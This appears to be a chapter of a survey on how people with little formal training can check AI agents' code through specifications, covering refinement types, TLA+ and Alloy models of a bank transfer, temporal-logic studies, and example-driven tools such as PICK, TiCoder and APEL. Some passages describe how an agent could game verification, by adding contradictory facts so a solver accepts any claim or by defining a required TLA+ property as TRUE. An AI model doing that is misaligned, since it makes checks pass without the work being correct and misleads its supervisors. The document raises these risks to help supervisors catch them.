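Even with that help, several newcomers wrote conditions that were too weak. In an exercise on removing the first item from a queue, one participant required only that the queue be smaller afterwards, when it should have been exactly one item shorter. Code that emptied the whole queue would have passed. Similarly, a condition for a transfer that required only that the payer's balance go down would let the code take all 100 for a payment of 30. The newcomers who made such mistakes noticed them only when they saw the solutions.

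One newcomer developed a habit that would suit a supervisor. This participant took a failed check as proof that something needed fixing, but after a successful check went back to see whether the conditions were too permissive.

More alarmingly, every property in an experienced user's program passed after the user added a new measure. The measure was the opposite of another function, so the solver's facts contradicted each other. A solver rejects a program only if it finds a counterexample that fits all the given facts. No values fit contradictory facts, so the solver accepts every conclusion, including false ones. An agent could introduce such a contradiction by accident or, as a later section discusses, exploit it.

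A false assumption can have a similar effect. LiquidHaskell does not check an annotation that begins with `assume`. Domínguez and Spiwack used one for a function whose behaviour the solver could not easily prove, and they advise programmers to make a habit of justifying their assumptions. They warn that a wrong assumption can lead to anything from incorrect results to security holes. A supervisor can search for `assume` in a few seconds, but judging whether the assumption is true may require reading the code.

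Types can also make correct code look incomplete. In another exercise, a function that combined two lists handled only the first item of one list when the other was empty. Two participants found this confusing, and one thought the code had missed some cases. The code was correct because the type required one list to be exactly one item longer than the other. A supervisor who read an agent's code without its types could mistakenly report a bug.

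### Why the results differ

Participants in the two studies did different tasks. The LiquidJava participants read and wrote short conditions, mostly about one number or the state of one object. The LiquidHaskell newcomers had to relate the sizes of several lists and define measures, and the experienced users had also written parts of proofs by hand. In both studies, people did well with conditions they could understand at a glance and worse with conditions that involved several parts of a program. In the LiquidJava study, 43% of participants fully succeeded with class fields, which suggests that using Java does not remove the difficulty.

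The language used to write the conditions also matters. LiquidJava's designers kept its conditions close to Java and used a survey to choose the notation. LiquidHaskell's conditions look like Haskell but can use only some of its functions, and five newcomers were unsure which ones. A name can also mean one thing in a type and another in the code below it. One participant stared at such a case for three minutes before asking for help.

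Differences between the two studies' participants probably explain less. Most people in both studies were new to refinement types, and Haskell programmers are, if anything, more used to elaborate types than Java programmers. But the LiquidHaskell study also sought out experienced users, who had met problems that don't arise in a short session. Gamboa and colleagues caution that their counts do not measure how common each barrier is. Everyone in both studies was a programmer.

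The results favour modest use of refinement types for supervision. A programmer can probably read `0 < amount && amount <= balance` correctly with almost no training, and an accountant who writes spreadsheet formulas might too. Fonseca, who worked on both studies, recommends liquid types mainly for lightweight checks that need no manual proof, and Lean for the rest.

### Adoption

Programmers have had liquid types for well over a decade, with versions for C, JavaScript, Haskell, Java, Rust and other languages. Fonseca writes that none has become mainstream, and that LiquidHaskell is not mainstream even among Haskell programmers. Six of the seven experienced users in the 2025 study were former users. Some no longer needed proofs, and others had moved to languages without liquid types. Most had used LiquidHaskell only in academic work.

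The known applications are specialised. STORM, a tool for building web applications, uses LiquidHaskell to describe the data that passes between an application's layers. Researchers have used Flux, which adds liquid types to Rust, to track the meaning of database queries. F\* combines refinement types with more powerful and more laborious proofs. It has reached far more people indirectly, because Firefox includes cryptographic code that researchers verified in F\*.

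Simpler checks have worked better for beginners. Java's Checker Framework lets programmers add labels to types, such as one for values that are never null, without writing arithmetic conditions. Ernst reports in *Michael Ernst's research interests* that checkers built with it found real errors in existing software, and that first-year computer science students have used one to remove null errors from their course projects. Programmers also write null checks more often than any other kind of contract. A null check would catch a transfer to a missing account but not a transfer of −30.

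Domínguez and Spiwack want refinement types to become part of everyday programming, but concede that the technology is not ready. In their compiler example, they added a refined type to a function without changing its code. By contrast, twelve participants in the LiquidHaskell study said they had to write their programs differently to satisfy the checker. An agent could do that rewriting, but the resulting code might be harder for a person to read. One experienced user had split a function for deleting an item into many small ones to make the proofs pass.

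There is little research on models that write refinement types compared with the work on Dafny. *Barista*, by Gamboa, Canelas and colleagues, presents AI agents that write class protocols. Fewer than half of the Java developers could use this kind of annotation without an explanation, but all of them could after a four-minute video. Writing class protocols may therefore be a good job for an agent, and a supervisor with the same preparation might be able to review the result.

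LiquidJava's developers are also trying to make failed checks easier to understand. Experienced LiquidHaskell users complained of messages that filled a screen with formulas or gave only something like "5 is not less than 4". The redesigned messages in *Improving the usability of LiquidJava* work through a counterexample instead. In one case, where a result must be greater than 0, the message shows that if x is 1, then 1 / 2 in whole-number division gives 0. The developers plan to test the new messages on 30 Java programmers.

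## Lightweight formal methods: small models of a design

None of the formalisms so far can guarantee the fourth requirement, that `transfer` stay correct when two calls run at once. The contracts and refinement types each described one call, and the property-based tests made one transfer at a time. To cover two simultaneous calls, a specification has to describe the orders in which their steps can happen. Lightweight formal methods do this with a model, a short description of a design that leaves out most of the program. A person or an agent can write the model before any code exists, and a tool then searches it for faults.

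*Forge* (Nelson, Greenman and colleagues, 2024) traces lightweight formal methods to a 1996 article by Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing. The goal of these methods is to find bugs in part of a system, not to prove that the whole system has none. The best-known languages for writing small models of a design are TLA+, from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, and Alloy, which Jackson designed.

### Two transfers of 80

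A TLA+ model lists a system's variables, its starting states, the steps that may change the variables and the properties the system must have (Bisharat, Nazari et al., *ALIAS*, 2026). A tool called TLC then works out every state the system can reach and checks the properties.

The model below has one paying account with 100, one receiving account with 50, and two calls that each try to move 80.

```tla
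EXTENDS Integers
VARIABLES payer, receiver, seen, stage
Calls == {1, 2}

Init == /\ payer = 100
        /\ receiver = 50
        /\ seen  = [c \in Calls |-> 0]
        /\ stage = [c \in Calls |-> "start"]

Read(c) == /\ stage[c] = "start"
           /\ seen'  = [seen EXCEPT ![c] = payer]
           /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![c] = "read"]
           /\ UNCHANGED <<payer, receiver>>

Write(c) == /\ stage[c] = "read"
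            /\ seen[c] >= 80
            /\ payer'    = seen[c] - 80
            /\ receiver' = receiver + 80
            /\ stage'    = [stage EXCEPT ![c] = "done"]
            /\ UNCHANGED seen

Next == \E c \in Calls : Read(c) \/ Write(c)

TotalUnchanged == payer + receiver = 150
```

The sign `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and a prime, as in `payer'`, marks a value after the step. `Read` stores the payer's balance as the call sees it. `Write` works out the payer's new balance from that stored value, but adds 80 to whatever the receiver has at that moment. `Next` lets either call take its next step at any time. (The model simply stops when no call can continue, so the user has to switch off TLC's separate check for systems that get stuck.)

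TLC finds that `TotalUnchanged` can fail, and lists the steps that lead there:

| Step | Payer | Receiver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Call 1 reads 100 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Call 2 reads 100 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Call 1 writes | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Call 2 writes | 20 | 210 | 230 |

The model has only 11 reachable states, and the two calls can interleave in six ways. In two of these, one call finishes before the other starts, so the second call reads 20 and stops. In the other four, both calls read 100 before either writes, and the total ends at 230.

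The Python contract could catch this fault only if two calls happened to overlap, but TLC tries every order of the steps. If the designer merges `Read` and `Write` into a single step, as a lock on the account would, TLC finds no violation.

### What a bound leaves out

In Alloy, a user describes sets of things and the relations between them. The Alloy Analyzer searches for a counterexample with a SAT solver, which is like an SMT solver but handles only true-or-false variables. The user sets a scope, which limits how many things of each kind and how many steps the search may include. Jovanovic and Sullivan's *Right or Wrong* includes a model of a computer's trash can, for which the Analyzer considers up to three files and ten steps.

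According to Formal Methods Europe, an association for the field, any counterexample from such a search is a true violation of the property, but the Analyzer can miss violations that need a larger scope. In practice, most counterexamples turn up in small scopes.

The transfer model is also limited to two calls, two accounts and one amount. Suppose an agent repairs the fault by making the second call wait, but leaves room for only one waiting call, so a third call overwrites the second. A search with two calls would miss this new fault however detailed the model was, but a search with three could expose it.

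Larger bounds soon require much more computation. If every call takes two steps, three calls can interleave in 90 ways, four in 2,520 and five in 113,400. The tools avoid trying each order separately, but the computation still grows quickly. Someone who can't read TLA+ can at least ask how many calls, accounts and amounts the search covered.

### From the model to the code

Even an exhaustive search covers only the model. `Write` changes both balances in one step, whereas real code may update one account and then the other. If the program crashes between the two updates, 80 disappears, but the model has no state in which this can happen.

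Real code may also read the receiving balance before adding to it. If both calls read 50, both write 130, and the accounts end at 20 and 130. The total is still 150, so `TotalUnchanged` holds, although the bank has told two customers that it moved 80 and the receiver has gained 80 only once. The model would need more steps to catch this, and a rule that the receiver gains 80 for every accepted transfer.

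The second technique compares the real code with a trusted version, as many property-based tests do. The trusted version is an executable reference model, which for the bank could be this:

```python
class ModelBank:
    def __init__(self, balance):
        self.balance = dict(balance)

    def transfer(self, payer, receiver, amount):
        ok = payer != receiver and 0 < amount <= self.balance[payer]
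        if ok:
            self.balance[payer] -= amount
            self.balance[receiver] += amount
        return ok
```

When requests arrive one at a time, the model and the real bank must give the same answers and balances. When requests arrive simultaneously, the real bank's result must match what the model produces by handling them one at a time in at least one order. With two transfers of 80, the model accepts one and refuses the other in either order, and the balances end at 20 and 130. The real bank fails if it ends at 20 and 210, or if it accepts both transfers and ends at 20 and 130.

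This definition of "correct when two transfers run at once" requires no new notation. But the test catches the fault only if the real calls overlap at the wrong moment, so it can't replace TLC's search.

A reference model is most useful when it is much shorter than the real system. Amazon's storage service S3 uses nodes that store data under a name and return it on request. A reference for such a node can be little more than a dictionary, while the real node must also manage disks and recover from failures. Pierce reports that Amazon used PropTest, a property-based testing tool for Rust, to check that a new node matched a reference implementation. Amazon combined these tests with model checking, the kind of search that TLC performs. A reference implementation is ordinary code, so programmers can read and correct it without learning a modelling language.

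Cedar is Amazon's language for rules about who may access what. Its reference is a formal model, and Amazon used property-based tests to compare the working implementation with that model. Writing a formal model takes more training, but people can also prove things about it. Those proofs are evidence about the real code only to the extent that the tests show the code matches the model.

### Rules about time

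`TotalUnchanged` is a rule about each state by itself. Rules about the order of events often use linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, show them in words, letters and symbols. Here are three rules for a bank:

| In words | In letters | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| The total is always 150 | `G(total = 150)` | □(total = 150) |
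| Whenever someone requests a transfer, the bank eventually answers | `G(requested → F(answered))` | □(requested → ◇answered) |
| No money moves until the customer approves | `(not moved) U approved` | ¬moved U approved |

`G` means "always", `F` "eventually" and `U` "until". A fourth operator, `X` or ○, means "in the next state".

A model in which nothing ever happens satisfies the first rule. A bank that never responds to a request violates the second rule, but one that refuses everybody satisfies it.

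The second and third formulas are also easy to get wrong. Without the outer `G`, the second covers only a request made at the very first moment. Prasad and colleagues introduce the operators with several examples, one of which says that an acquired lock is eventually released. It has no "always", so strictly it covers only a lock acquired at the start. The third formula requires the customer to approve at some point, which "until" does not imply in English. If the customer never approves, the bank violates the rule even though it has moved no money.

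### How people misread temporal formulas

Even researchers commonly make mistakes like these. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a talk in which a roboticist introduced temporal logic incorrectly and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They first collected likely mistakes from a class of 90 students, then tested three more groups on short formulas about coloured lights or a locomotive. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

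| Group | Writing a formula from English | Explaining a formula in English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in an applied logic course | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 22 of them in formal methods | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students from a later year, who thought aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". Many people also misread "until" in the way described above, including half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11.

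Another mistake was in expressing the rule that a red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. One researcher wrote `eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))`, where `after` means "in the next state". This requires the light to be on in some state and off in every later one, but it also allows the light to be on in any number of earlier states.

The participants had no tool to check what their formulas meant, so the error rates may be lower in real work. But a checker won't catch every mistake, because the formula and the system can be wrong in the same way. Some of the errors also came from ambiguous questions. Eighteen of the 57 students' answers fitted a reasonable reading of the English that the researchers had not intended, so even a one-sentence exercise can have an intent gap.

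*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, included students in an embedded systems course who had only a textbook to learn from. The students were wrong on 66% of the formulas they wrote, 48% of those they explained, and 27% of the questions that asked whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. After a lecture, the same class took a longer and harder test and got 63%, 39% and 20% wrong on the same three tasks.

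Specialists at a symposium, who answered questions about a version of the logic for finite sequences, were wrong on 34%, 20% and 8%. The questions differed between groups, so the researchers warn against comparing percentages across them. But in every group, writing was the hardest of these tasks and judging a concrete sequence was the easiest. A supervisor who only has to say whether a sequence of events is acceptable doesn't need to understand a formula. The next section covers tools built on that idea.

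### Learning Alloy

Beginners struggle to write Alloy, even though it has a reputation as one of the friendlier formal methods. In *An Empirical Study Assessing Software Modeling in Alloy*, Mansoor, Bagheri and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to repair ten bugs in three models. The 17 novices averaged 5.6 out of 10, and the 13 more experienced participants averaged 8.6.

Sixteen of the participants also received a partial model of a linked list to complete. None of the eight novices correctly described how to insert or remove an item. Of the other eight, two described insertion correctly and three described removal correctly. These were the parts of the exercise that described a change from one state to the next, as the steps of a transfer model do. Nearly all the participants had studied computing, and the researchers left out several people who gave up because they didn't understand Alloy,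 so the results probably make the language look easier than it is.

Jovanovic and Sullivan analysed 93,283 attempts at Alloy exercises by master's students at two Portuguese universities. Of these, 25% were correct, 29% did not compile, and 45% compiled but had the wrong meaning. Students could try an exercise repeatedly, so these figures don't show how many students eventually succeeded.

One exercise asked for a rule that a protected file is never in the trash. Some students wrote `no Protected & Trash`, which covers only the first state, instead of `always no Protected & Trash`. The website compared each attempt with a hidden correct answer and showed a case in which they differed. A supervisor has no such answer to compare against, so they can spot a rule that is too weak only by noticing that the tool allows something it shouldn't. A rule that is too strict is harder to spot, because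 they have to notice that a legitimate case never appears.

Better teaching tools seem to help. Nelson and colleagues built Forge, a version of Alloy for a course at Brown University whose only prerequisite was an introductory programming course. Forge has three language levels, and students start with one that leaves out Alloy's most confusing features. The course had 92 students in 2022 and 64 in 2023. For their midterm projects, 59 of 77 groups used the simplest level, modelling things as varied as board games, fast-food orders and chemical reactions.

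Forge also lets people draw a model's results in a form that suits the subject, such as a river with animals crossing it. Many students found these drawings easier to follow than the standard diagrams. But the teachers had designed them for correct models, and they could be misleading when a model was faulty, for instance by showing arrows that pointed the wrong way. An agent could produce similar drawings for a supervisor, but they could mislead in the same way. The evaluation had no comparison group, so it can't separate Forge's effect from that of a good course.

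In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma'ayan and Maoz studied a task closer to supervising an agent. Their 20 participants wrote temporal specifications, and a tool called Spectra used these to generate controllers, the programs that decide what a device does next. The participants still had to program the simulations in which the controllers ran. All were senior computing students who could program but had no experience of formal methods. After a four-week introduction, they worked in pairs on controllers for robots and traffic lights. The researchers taught them what Spectra's notation meant, but not the logic behind it.

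The students produced 88 specifications over the semester, so people without formal training can do this work. But the specifications soon grew long, with a median of 47 lines for a simple robot and about 200 for a traffic junction. Students also wrote specifications that no program could satisfy, and struggled to work out why the tool had rejected them.

### Teaching people to write specifications

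Shriram Krishnamurthi and Tim Nelson, who worked on both Forge and the studies of temporal logic, think better notation won't be enough. In *The Human in Formal Methods*, they argue that writing specifications needs its own teaching methods and tools. Nearly every formal method requires somebody to write a specification, but teachers can't simply reuse programming lessons, because specifications differ too much from programs. In particular, someone writing a specification has to consider every possible behaviour of a system.

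The Forge course later provided some support for this argument. After almost two months of modelling, one student still thought of `next_state` as a function to call on an already computed true-or-false value, as in a program.

Krishnamurthi and Nelson propose small steps so that beginners don't face a blank page. Students first describe the data, then write concrete examples (such as the two transfers of 80) that should or should not satisfy the specification, and only then write the general rule. They also want tools that check each step, which is possible in a classroom because the teacher already has the right answer. A tool can test a student's examples against correct and deliberately faulty specifications to show whether the student has understood the problem.

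This second part of the proposal can't be used to supervise an agent on a new task, because nobody has a correct specification to compare with. The sequence of steps is still usable, and a domain expert could do the early ones without using formal logic.

In experiments with students, the smallest examples that fit a specification were not necessarily the most helpful for understanding a system. This complicates the usual advice to keep examples small. Model finders such as Alloy can search for these smallest examples, much as Hypothesis shrinks a counterexample.

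Krishnamurthi and Nelson hope that formal methods can eventually reach the general public, "from children to retirees", but the classroom evidence comes from students who could already program.

### TLA+ at Amazon

Amazon's engineers report much more success than the classroom studies suggest. They have used TLA+ since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 article by Chris Newcombe and five colleagues. Amazon's own account, quoted in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), was that seven teams were using TLA+ and that it had been valuable on ten large systems. On each system, it either exposed subtle bugs that the engineers were sure they would have missed, or gave them the confidence to make aggressive optimisations.

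The engineers wrote the models themselves. Engineers from entry level to principal learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks. Some did this without help, in the evenings and at weekends.

These reports come from people who had chosen the method and wanted colleagues to adopt it. A useful result is also easier to get than a correct answer in a test, because a model that exposes one serious bug is worth the effort even if another of its rules lacks an "always". The engineers also knew their systems well and could run TLC after every change. Two to three weeks is believable for a professional programmer under those conditions, but it is little evidence of how long an accountant who writes spreadsheet macros would need.

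The models also served as documentation. Brooker (2024) quotes a paper on one of Amazon's databases, whose developers used TLA+ to understand their protocols, check them, and document them with extensive comments. The developers thought the documentation was perhaps the most useful of the three. Its readers were presumably other engineers, so this doesn't show that a manager or customer could have followed it.

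Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) reports dozens of TLA+ projects at Amazon over more than ten years. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025) describes a wider set of methods, including the state-machine-based modelling language P, property-based tests, and fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause failures to see how a system responds.

### TLA+ written by AI

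An agent could write the model and spare its supervisor those weeks of learning, but AI systems wrote such models unreliably in 2026 tests. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari et al., 2026) tested how well AI systems write TLA+ from English descriptions, using TLC to check the results. The best system was correct 16% of the time, and no open model was correct more than 1% of the time. All the systems wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+.

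Part of the problem was the grading. TLC looks up each property by name, so an answer failed if its names didn't match those in the test's settings, and the description often left those names out. When the researchers supplied the names, the best score rose to 26%.

In October, *ALIAS* removed this distortion by comparing behaviour. An answer passed only if it allowed exactly the same behaviour as the human-written model, so a model in which nothing ever happens would fail. Claude Opus 4.8 was correct in 38% of its attempts and GPT-5 in 11%. Agents can probably do better now, because each attempt was a single answer, whereas an agent can run TLC and revise its work. Developers have also released stronger systems since then.

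The name-based grading also accepted some answers it should have rejected. Bisharat and colleagues point out that an answer could define a required property as `TRUE` and pass. An agent could likewise define `TotalUnchanged` as `TRUE`, and TLC would report no violation. The supervisor therefore has to read the definition, as with helper definitions in Dafny. In the transfer model, the definition is one line, `payer + receiver = 150`, which most people can understand. The steps are harder to read, but the supervisor can ask the agent for a few complete runs, laid out like the table of the two transfers, and check whether the bank should behave that way.

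## Judging a specification by concrete examples

A few complete runs of a model can help a supervisor check one specification. Concrete cases can also help a supervisor choose among several specifications without reading any of them. The approach relies on most people finding it easier to say whether an answer looks right than to produce one.

Many cases are no help in choosing, though. Suppose an agent proposes two rules for accepting a transfer:

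```
A:   0 < amount  and  amount <= balance
B:   0 < amount  and  amount <  balance
```

A transfer of 30 from an account holding 100 satisfies both rule A and rule B, so approving it doesn't help the supervisor choose between them. A solver can instead search for values that satisfy rule A but not rule B, such as a balance of 1 and an amount of 1. The supervisor then only has to decide whether the bank should accept the transfer if Ana has 1 and sends all of it, and either answer eliminates one of the rules.

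### How PICK chooses cases

PICK, a tool from Brown University, turns this idea into a procedure. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. The user describes in English what they want, and a language model proposes several candidate specifications, usually about four.
2. PICK groups candidates that mean the same thing, then looks for cases that some candidates allow and others forbid. It shows the user two cases at a time.
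3. The user accepts or rejects each case, or marks it as unsure.
4. If the user accepts a case, every candidate that allows it gets an upvote and every other candidate gets a downvote. If the user rejects a case, every candidate that allows it gets a downvote.
5. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. PICK stops when one candidate remains and has at least one upvote, or when none remains.

Rejecting a case gives no candidate an upvote, so a candidate can't win merely because the user disliked all the others. PICK normally requires two downvotes to eliminate a candidate, which protects against slips by the user. In early trials one downvote was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate. When candidates differ on only one case, such as two patterns that disagree only about empty text, PICK has to eliminate on one downvote, and a slip can decide the outcome.

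If no candidate remains, either none of them fits or the user's answers contradict one another. The user can reword the request, and PICK applies the earlier answers to the new candidates, so the user doesn't have to judge the same examples again.

PICK shows cases in pairs because research on learning suggests that people notice a feature more easily when they see examples that differ in it. A case can separate two candidates and still be uninformative to the user. For example, the date 10-10-2012 doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first, whereas 22-04-2012 does. PICK therefore also gets cases from the language model and lets users add their own.

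### Finding a pattern for file paths

A regular expression is a compact pattern that describes a set of texts, such as all valid times or postal codes. Programmers use regular expressions widely and often misread them. In one example from Prasad and colleagues, a user asks a language model for a regular expression that matches Unix file paths, and the model returns four candidates, A to D. The table shows the user's answers and each candidate's running total of downvotes.

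| Case | User's answer | Candidates that match it | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | Accept | A, D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `../a/` | Accept | B, D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| `/a` | Accept | A, D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| `//` | Reject | A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The second answer eliminates C, the third eliminates B and the fourth eliminates A. D remains, with three upvotes. The user has chosen a pattern by judging four short strings, without having to read the patterns.

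The last answer is debatable, because most Unix systems accept `//` as another name for the top-level directory. If the user had accepted `//`, A and D would both have had one downvote, and the user would have had to answer more questions. PICK finds the candidate that best fits the user's answers, so it can't correct a user who is mistaken about file paths.

### Which formalisms qualify

PICK needs a language that is closed under negation and intersection. If the language can express two candidates, A and B, it can also express "not B" and "A and not B", which describes cases that separate the two. It must be decidable whether two candidates mean the same thing, because otherwise the tool might search forever for a difference that doesn't exist. The tool must also be able to produce actual cases that a person can assess at a glance.

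Lightweight formal methods come closest to meeting all these conditions. Temporal logic over a few true-or-false facts meets the formal conditions, and Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on it. Alloy also meets the formal conditions, but only within a bounded scope. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that domain experts can use the examples Alloy draws to spot errors or clarify requirements.

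Refinement types also qualify as long as they stay within their decidable logic, as rules A and B above do. The cases consist of only a few numbers, so they are easy to judge. Outside that logic, the solver may be unable to determine whether two conditions are equivalent.

Contracts in general don't qualify, because Python assertions can contain arbitrary code and Dafny's quantifiers range over infinitely many values. But fixing the number of accounts at three makes "every other account" a single account, and the transfer contract becomes simple arithmetic. Suppose one candidate requires only that the total stay the same, and another also requires that other accounts keep their balances. This case separates them:

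| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Ana pays Ben 30 | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| After | 100 | 80 | 30 |

Anyone who can read the table can see that Cleo has paid Ana's bill.

Property-based tests are ordinary code, so no tool can always decide whether two properties are equivalent. But a tool can run both on many random pairs of before-and-after states and keep a pair on which they disagree. If it finds none, the properties may be equivalent, or they may differ only on inputs the generator never produced, such as values above 10,000.

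### PICK with 50 people per condition

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regular expressions, access-control policies (rules about who may do what with which resource) and temporal logic. They recruited 50 paid participants online for each condition. All participants needed programming experience, and those who worked on policies or temporal logic also needed to know some Boolean logic. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who don't program.

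For regular expressions and policies, one group inspected a list of candidates and chose from it. A second group judged cases with the list in view, and a third judged cases without seeing it. The table gives the share of people who reached the right answer.

| Task | By inspection | Cases, list visible | Cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a `b` in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
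| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy for accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy for student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Policy for servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

In the first task, words could contain only the letters a and b and had to be at least two letters long. Of the 50 people who inspected the list, 19 chose a pattern that matches only words with an even number of letters. The three-letter word `aba` exposes the mistake, but only if somebody thinks to try it.

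Judging cases clearly helped with the words, the dates and the accounting policy. It made no significant difference for variable names or the policy on servers and firewalls. For times and student grades, only one of the two groups that judged cases did significantly better than the inspection group. Those two results could be due to chance, because the researchers made 21 comparisons. Seeing the list made no significant difference on any task.

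The dates result probably overstates how well PICK works. None of the four candidates was correct, so the right answer was to eliminate them all, and PICK's users tend to do that even when they shouldn't. In the policy study, which always included a correct candidate, people who judged cases were two to four times as likely to eliminate every candidate as those who inspected the list. Wrongly eliminating everything is still safer than picking a subtly wrong policy, because someone left with no policy knows there is a problem.

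Experience with regular expressions did not obviously help. None of the 13 people in the inspection group who said they regularly used or wrote them solved both the words and the dates. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because at the group's overall success rates only about one person in 17 would be expected to solve both. But it gives no reason to think that frequent users can safely approve a pattern by reading it.

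For temporal logic, the researchers compared PICK's users with trained people from the two earlier studies by Greenman and colleagues. The candidate formulas were ones those trained people had written, including incorrect ones. One rule from those studies required a red light to be on in exactly one state. A sequence in which the light comes on, goes off, comes on again and then stays off distinguishes the correct formula from a common wrong one, and a novice only has to notice that the light came on twice.

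Across three such rules, PICK's users were right 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained groups. Only the rule about one state showed a significant difference on its own. The comparison favours PICK, because its users chose among candidates that included the right answer, while the trained people wrote a formula from scratch. The results show that novices can reach a correct formula as often as trained people who write their own, at least on these rules, but not that the novices understand the formula.

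The work was moderate. Participants who reached the correct formula judged a median of 8 cases when there were three candidates, 16 when there were seven, and 14 when there were nine. Each case was a short sequence ending in a loop that participants had to imagine repeating forever, so judging one took more thought than judging a file path.

Even with PICK, 16% to 42% of participants got each of the regular-expression and policy tasks wrong. The participants were paid strangers with nothing at stake, and someone whose own money is in the accounts might take more care. The policies were also much shorter than real ones. Longer policies are harder to inspect, but each case is still a single request, such as a teaching assistant asking to grade a submitted assignment, so PICK's advantage could be larger in practice.

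### TiCoder: the same idea with tests

An earlier tool, TiCoder, chooses among programs instead of specifications. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who requests a function that checks whether text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". A language model writes several versions of the function and several tests. TiCoder then asks the user whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc`. If the user says no, because they meant exactly two sequences, TiCoder discards every version that accepts it.

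To choose a question, TiCoder runs every test on every version. It counts the versions that pass each test and the versions that fail it, then scores the test by dividing the smaller count by the larger. A test that splits the versions evenly scores 1 and removes half of them whatever the user answers. A test that every version passes scores 0. The tests the user approves stay with the code and also serve as a small specification for later changes.

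Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with 15 programmers, most of them doctoral students. Each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. One assistant only showed the five programs. Another first asked whether two tests should pass, and the third asked for the correct output for those tests' inputs.

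| | No questions | Pass or fail | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was significant, but the one from 40% to 64% was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the reported load, but the differences in time were not significant. Some of the benefit came from having less to read, because correct answers removed one or two of the wrong programs before the participant saw any code.

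The difference between recognition and recall was especially clear in one task, where the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw a test that gave 0 as the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] correctly approved it. When other participants had to supply the answer themselves, half said 3, apparently because they had forgotten that counting started at 0.

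Recognition also has a weakness, because a proposed answer can mislead a person as well as remind them of a rule they had overlooked. If the tool had proposed 3, some participants might have approved that instead. TiCoder, unlike PICK, acts on a single answer, so one mistake discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

They also simulated a user who always answers correctly, which showed the best the method could do. On one set of short Python problems, a version of GPT-4 was right 67% of the time on its first attempt and 82% after one answer from the simulated user. Models now solve far more of these problems unaided, but a better model still can't determine which of two reasonable meanings the user intended.

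### People who can't read the code

The best evidence on people who can't read the candidates comes from SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) recruited 11 university students with no computer science degree or SQL experience. Their tool, APEL, took an English question and a language model's candidate queries for it, built a tiny database on which the queries gave different results, and asked the students which result was right.

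To answer one question, a query had to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible but wrong query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, and returns the names on both lists. Even experts can miss this error when reading the query. APEL could expose it with a database in which Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat. The query would return Alice, but it shouldn't, because neither student has both pets.

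The databases had about eight records on average, and each student answered about two questions per query. The students' individual answers were right 72% of the time. APEL combined answers from several students, giving more weight to those who seemed reliable, and chose the correct query 75% of the time. Database experts who had written queries for the same questions were also correct 75% of the time, while the language model's first choice was correct 59% of the time. Two of the researchers had used APEL itself to decide which queries counted as correct. This may have favoured the students slightly, although these researchers kept the experts' version whenever a question was ambiguous.

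Perfect answers would have raised the students' score only to 88%, because the other 12% of questions had no correct candidate. The students also complained that the work was boring and that some sums, such as 170,115 plus 50,456, were tedious. Using small round numbers would be an easy improvement in cases meant for a supervisor. Prasad and colleagues left SQL out of PICK partly because checking a query's result often means comparing it with several tables. Also, no procedure can always decide whether two SQL queries are equivalent.

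Zhong and colleagues see their method as a step towards scalable oversight, since the students influenced the choice of programs they couldn't understand. But each program was a query that answered a single question, and nobody has shown that the same students could guide an agent in building a whole application.

### Errors that every candidate shares

With these methods, the user judges cases on which the candidate specifications disagree. If every candidate lets Ana pay herself and handles it the same way, none of these cases will involve a self-transfer.

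In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens with programs. In one of their examples, a function must return the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote functions that returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the problem's author wanted the largest whole number. The request doesn't say which, and asking the model again didn't reveal the ambiguity because it chose the same reading every time.

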